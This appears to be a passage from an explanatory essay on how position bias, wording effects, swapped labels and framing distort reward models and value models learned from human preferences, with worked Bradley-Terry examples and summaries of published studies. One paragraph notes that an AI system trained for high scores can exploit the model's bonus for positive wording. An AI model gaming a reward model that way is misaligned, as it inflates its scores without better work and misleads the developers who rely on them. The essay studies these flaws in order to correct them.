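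Suppose A's true score is 0.5 higher than B's, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns score gaps into choice shares, A wins 81.8% of the time when it comes first (a gap of 1.5) and 37.8% when it comes second (a gap of −0.5). With equal numbers of each order, A wins 59.8% overall, compared with 62.2% without the bias. A model that ignores order therefore learns a gap of 0.40 instead of 0.50.

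The direction of the preference always survives. Let d be the true gap, b the position bias, and σ the S-shaped curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. This curve always rises, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). A's share over both orders is therefore

½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)] = ½ + ½[σ(d + b) − σ(b − d)]

The last bracket is positive exactly when d + b > b − d, that is, when d > 0. So A wins more than half of the choices if and only if it is truly better, however strong the bias is and whichever position it favours.

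The proof requires equal numbers of each order. In the example, A would lose overall if it came first less than 28% of the time. With equal numbers, a strong bias doesn't reverse the learned gap but can shrink it almost to zero. With a position bias of 5, A wins 50.3% of choices and the learned gap is 0.014, which looks like the indifference that Won and colleagues warned about.

Developers who record the order can get a more accurate estimate by averaging the log-odds from the two orders than by pooling the judgments. The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses) are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so their average is exactly 0.5. A model with a separate term for position makes this correction during training, but it can't recover the preferences of a judge that always picks the same position.

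### A one-point bonus for wording

Suppose positive wording adds one point to any rating, and a collection of scenarios describes two equally good kinds of future, one with centralised societies and one with decentralised ones. If a coin toss decides whether each description gets positive wording, both kinds gain half a point on average, so the difference between their average ratings is unaffected. If 80% of the decentralised futures and only 20% of the centralised ones get positive wording, the decentralised futures gain 0.8 points on average and the centralised ones gain 0.2, so the decentralised futures falsely appear 0.6 points better.

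Random wording effects cancel well only over many descriptions. With 50 futures of each kind, the false gap would typically be around 0.1 in either direction. Writing more futures, or wording each one in several ways, would reduce it. Recruiting more raters for the same descriptions wouldn't, because each description keeps its wording.

Even with perfect balance, the model can learn to add the one-point bonus for positive wording, because the wording is part of its input. Anyone who writes a description for the model to score, including an AI system trained to get high scores, can then gain that point by using positive wording.

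*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related kind of confounding, in which users' goals influence both what they ask a chatbot and how they judge its answers. It recommends that developers control such factors when they collect data instead of gathering it passively. A writer who favours decentralised societies, and describes them more warmly, would create the 80–20 split without meaning to.

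Another approach is to train on ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that traced a model's reliance on irrelevant features to the average bias towards those features and their correlation with real quality. Adding pairs of equal quality to the training data reduced this reliance. The developer of a value model can easily make such pairs by describing one future in two wordings and labelling them equal, which pushes the difference between their scores towards zero. But someone has to judge whether the wordings are equivalent, which was difficult with the nuclear reactor requests in PluriHarms.

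### Swapped labels

Random mistakes in choices don't average out as cleanly as random noise in ratings. If people prefer a future with probability p, and a random share s of the labels name the wrong winner, that future wins this share of the labels:

½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

The option with the higher value still wins the majority of choices as long as s, the share of wrong labels, is below 50%, but by a smaller margin. In the illustration, J leads by 3 points in joint evaluation, so it would win 95% of the choices if every label were correct. If 20% of the labels were wrong, J would win 77%, and the model would learn a lead of 1.2 points.

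Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers, after swapping the winner and loser in some pairs to create wrong labels. The smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. The larger model's gap shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, since a model that fits its data fully should lose half the gap by the time 25% of the labels are wrong.

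Accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, showed little of the damage from swapped labels. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model reversed 11% of the preferences of the model trained on clean labels, but its accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

Wu also used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. At 50% swapped labels, the picks were no better than random, as expected, because labels swapped half the time contain no information. The damaged model's own scores for its picks still rose with the number of candidates, but this isn't evidence that the choices were improving, because any scorer's highest score rises as the list gets longer.

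Which labels were wrong mattered a great deal. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of the clean model's preferences, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. The explanation is plausible but not obvious from the mathematics, because a wrong label on a clear pair pushes the scores harder in the wrong direction.

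The kidney studies showed that people waver most on close pairs, with participants departing from their usual answer to a hard question about 14% of the time. Wu's test was harsher, reversing every close pair, which is more like a bias that all raters share. Separate evaluation in the S and J example would produce a similar pattern of errors, since it reverses many pairs where e and h conflict and none where they agree.

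### Different values that predict the same answers

At least two explanations fit the S and J answers. People may value futures at e + h, with separate evaluation hiding most of h. Or they may value futures at e + 0.1h, with comparison exaggerating h. Both explanations make the same prediction for every rating and choice, so we can't tell which is right by collecting more answers.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). The first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is trivial to prove, because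 the planner can ignore R and always produce the observed behaviour. For example, the behaviour of a man who spends his life helping the poor is also consistent with him wanting to harm them and being very bad at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data doesn't reveal what a person values, because some absurd explanations are very simple. For example, the person might want nothing and just follow fixed rules, or might want only to do exactly what he or she does. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity that predicts the same choices. Someone who values e + h and always picks the best option chooses the same things as someone who values −(e + h) and always picks the worst.

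The mirror image is the most convincing part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, reasoning that human ideas about bias contain a lot of detail. The success of physics is a possible objection to that conjecture, but it doesn't show how to use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The search for simple physical laws has gone well even though a "law" that listed every event in history would also fit the data.

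Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's values requires normative assumptions that observation can't supply. These are assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as reasoning well. Asking people which of their answers were mistakes doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because people's assessments of their own values also change with the order of the questions. Few would reject the normative assumption that equivalent wordings should get the same score, but Sunstein rejects, as a general rule, the assumption that side-by-side answers are the correct ones.

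Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred values if an adversary designs them. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumed model of human behaviour. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were rational apart from random noise did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

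In the illustration, a developer who accepts the joint values and knows that k is 0.1 can recover them from separate ratings by dividing the learned weight on h by 0.1. A developer who wrongly believes that k is 0.2 gives h half its proper weight, but still ranks J first (9.5 to 9). Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies the random error in the weight by 10, so it takes 100 times as many ratings to bring that error back down.

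### Varied wordings and reference information

The obvious remedy for framing is to show people opposite wordings and average their answers. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, work out what can be learned from such answers. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when the default is refusal, and 65% do so when the default is permission. If making an option the default never pushes anyone away from it, then 40% would give permission under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who are consistent, 53% prefer to give permission, compared with a plain average of 52.5% across the two policies.

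These two numbers always fall on the same side of 50%. If a wording pushes people in only one direction, a model trained on equal numbers of answers to both wordings will rank two options the way most people who give the same answer to both wordings do.

The preferences of the 25% who follow the default are unknown, so true support could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. For the disease problem, the same reasoning gives a range of 22% to 72% for the certain programme, which is too wide to be very useful. Inconsistent people may also have different preferences from the rest. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling.

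If wordings push different people in different directions, the option most people prefer can lose under every wording. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but half of them choose it only under the first wording and the other half only under the second. The remaining 40% always choose B. A then gets 30% of the choices under each wording, so averaging across the wordings won't reveal that most people prefer it.

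Goldin and Reck also assume that people who answer consistently are choosing what they prefer. They note that this assumption fails when a bias leads people to make the same mistake under every presentation. A rater who gives h a tenth of its proper weight under every wording is consistent, so varying the wording does not correct for k.

Reference information can raise k. In the Bayesian model of Dean and colleagues, a prior variance of 4 and an error variance of 36 make k equal to 0.1. The information must cut the error variance to 6 to raise k to 0.4. A smaller improvement narrows the lead of S without changing the ranking. At k = 0.3, for example, S still scores higher, 8.6 to 8.1. The range that a developer shows also affects the ratings, so a developer who chooses the range is partly choosing k.

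### Methods that combine ratings and comparisons

Collecting both ratings and comparisons is the most direct way to find out whether they conflict. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to collect both. Ratings are quick and give a rough picture of many items, while comparisons take more effort but are better at separating the best ones. In one simulation, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With the largest budget, using both raised the correlation with the true scores from about 0.6 to more than 0.9, on a measure that gave most weight to the best items. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each kind got at least 10% of the budget.

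The simulation generated both ratings and comparisons from a single true score for each item, so it couldn't test what happens when the two kinds of answer have different values behind them. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, make the same assumption. In their model, each item has one utility θ, and a thumbs-up rating is a comparison with an unseen threshold θ₀:

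P(i beats j) = Φ(β₁(θᵢ − θⱼ))

P(i gets a thumbs up) = Φ(β₀(θᵢ − θ₀))

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ, and β₁ and β₀ are the precisions of comparisons and ratings. Because both precisions are positive, the item with the higher utility must win the comparison and also get more thumbs up. No choice of precisions can make J win one and S the other. If the answers conflicted in this way, the model would treat the conflict as noise and fit a compromise that depends on the number of each kind of answer.

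The assumption may be harmless for familiar material. Goldberger and Rudi cite a 2020 study by Pérez-Ortiz and others in which a single utility fitted both kinds of human answer well once the model let their precision differ. The assumption is riskier for futures, which have many attributes like h.

Using ratings to decide what to compare adds another problem. In Fageot and colleagues' procedure, an item's chance of entering a comparison rises exponentially with its initial score. If S starts at 8.2 and J at 6.7, J will be compared less than a quarter as often as S, even though comparison would reveal J's strength.

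A more suitable model would give h one weight in joint evaluation and another in separate evaluation. If developers collected both kinds of answer about the same futures on the same response scale, they could estimate the two weights (1 and 0.1 in the illustration) and report the conflict. They would still have to choose which weight to use in the final score, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument they can't settle that choice from the data alone.

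### Adjusting how rational each choice seems

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary how much the model trusts each choice. They start from a common version of the Bradley-Terry formula that includes a rationality parameter β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers usually give β the same value for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias. They set β close to 1 when bias seems unlikely and close to 0 when it seems likely.

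Suppose three of four raters choose S over J. With β fixed at 1, training puts S ahead by 1.1. If the AI judge rates the choices of S as probably biased and gives each a β of 0.1, but gives the choice of J a β of 0.9, J ends up ahead by about 1.7. In general, J ends up ahead if its one choice has more than three times the β of each choice of S. But if all four raters choose S, S stays ahead whatever positive β values the judge assigns, so the method needs some raters to avoid the bias.

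Horter and colleagues tested the method on 29 types of bias, using questions with a known best answer. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these choices, a language model gave the best answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to 1.8%, while training with a variable β raised it to 67.6%. The improvement from varying β depended on the AI judge's accuracy. It was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

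The judge's task is much easier when the best answer is known. In the opening example of Horter and colleagues' paper, most people think that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. No comparable fact shows that choosing S over J is a mistake. The judge would already have to know how much h matters, which is what the developer wants the value model to learn.

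Horter and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people have true preferences behind their biased answers, and that letting an AI overrule what people say risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is fair when the suspected bias comes from wording or position, because most people would agree about what counts as an error. It is much weaker for joint and separate evaluation, because the researchers who study them disagree about which one distorts people's judgment.
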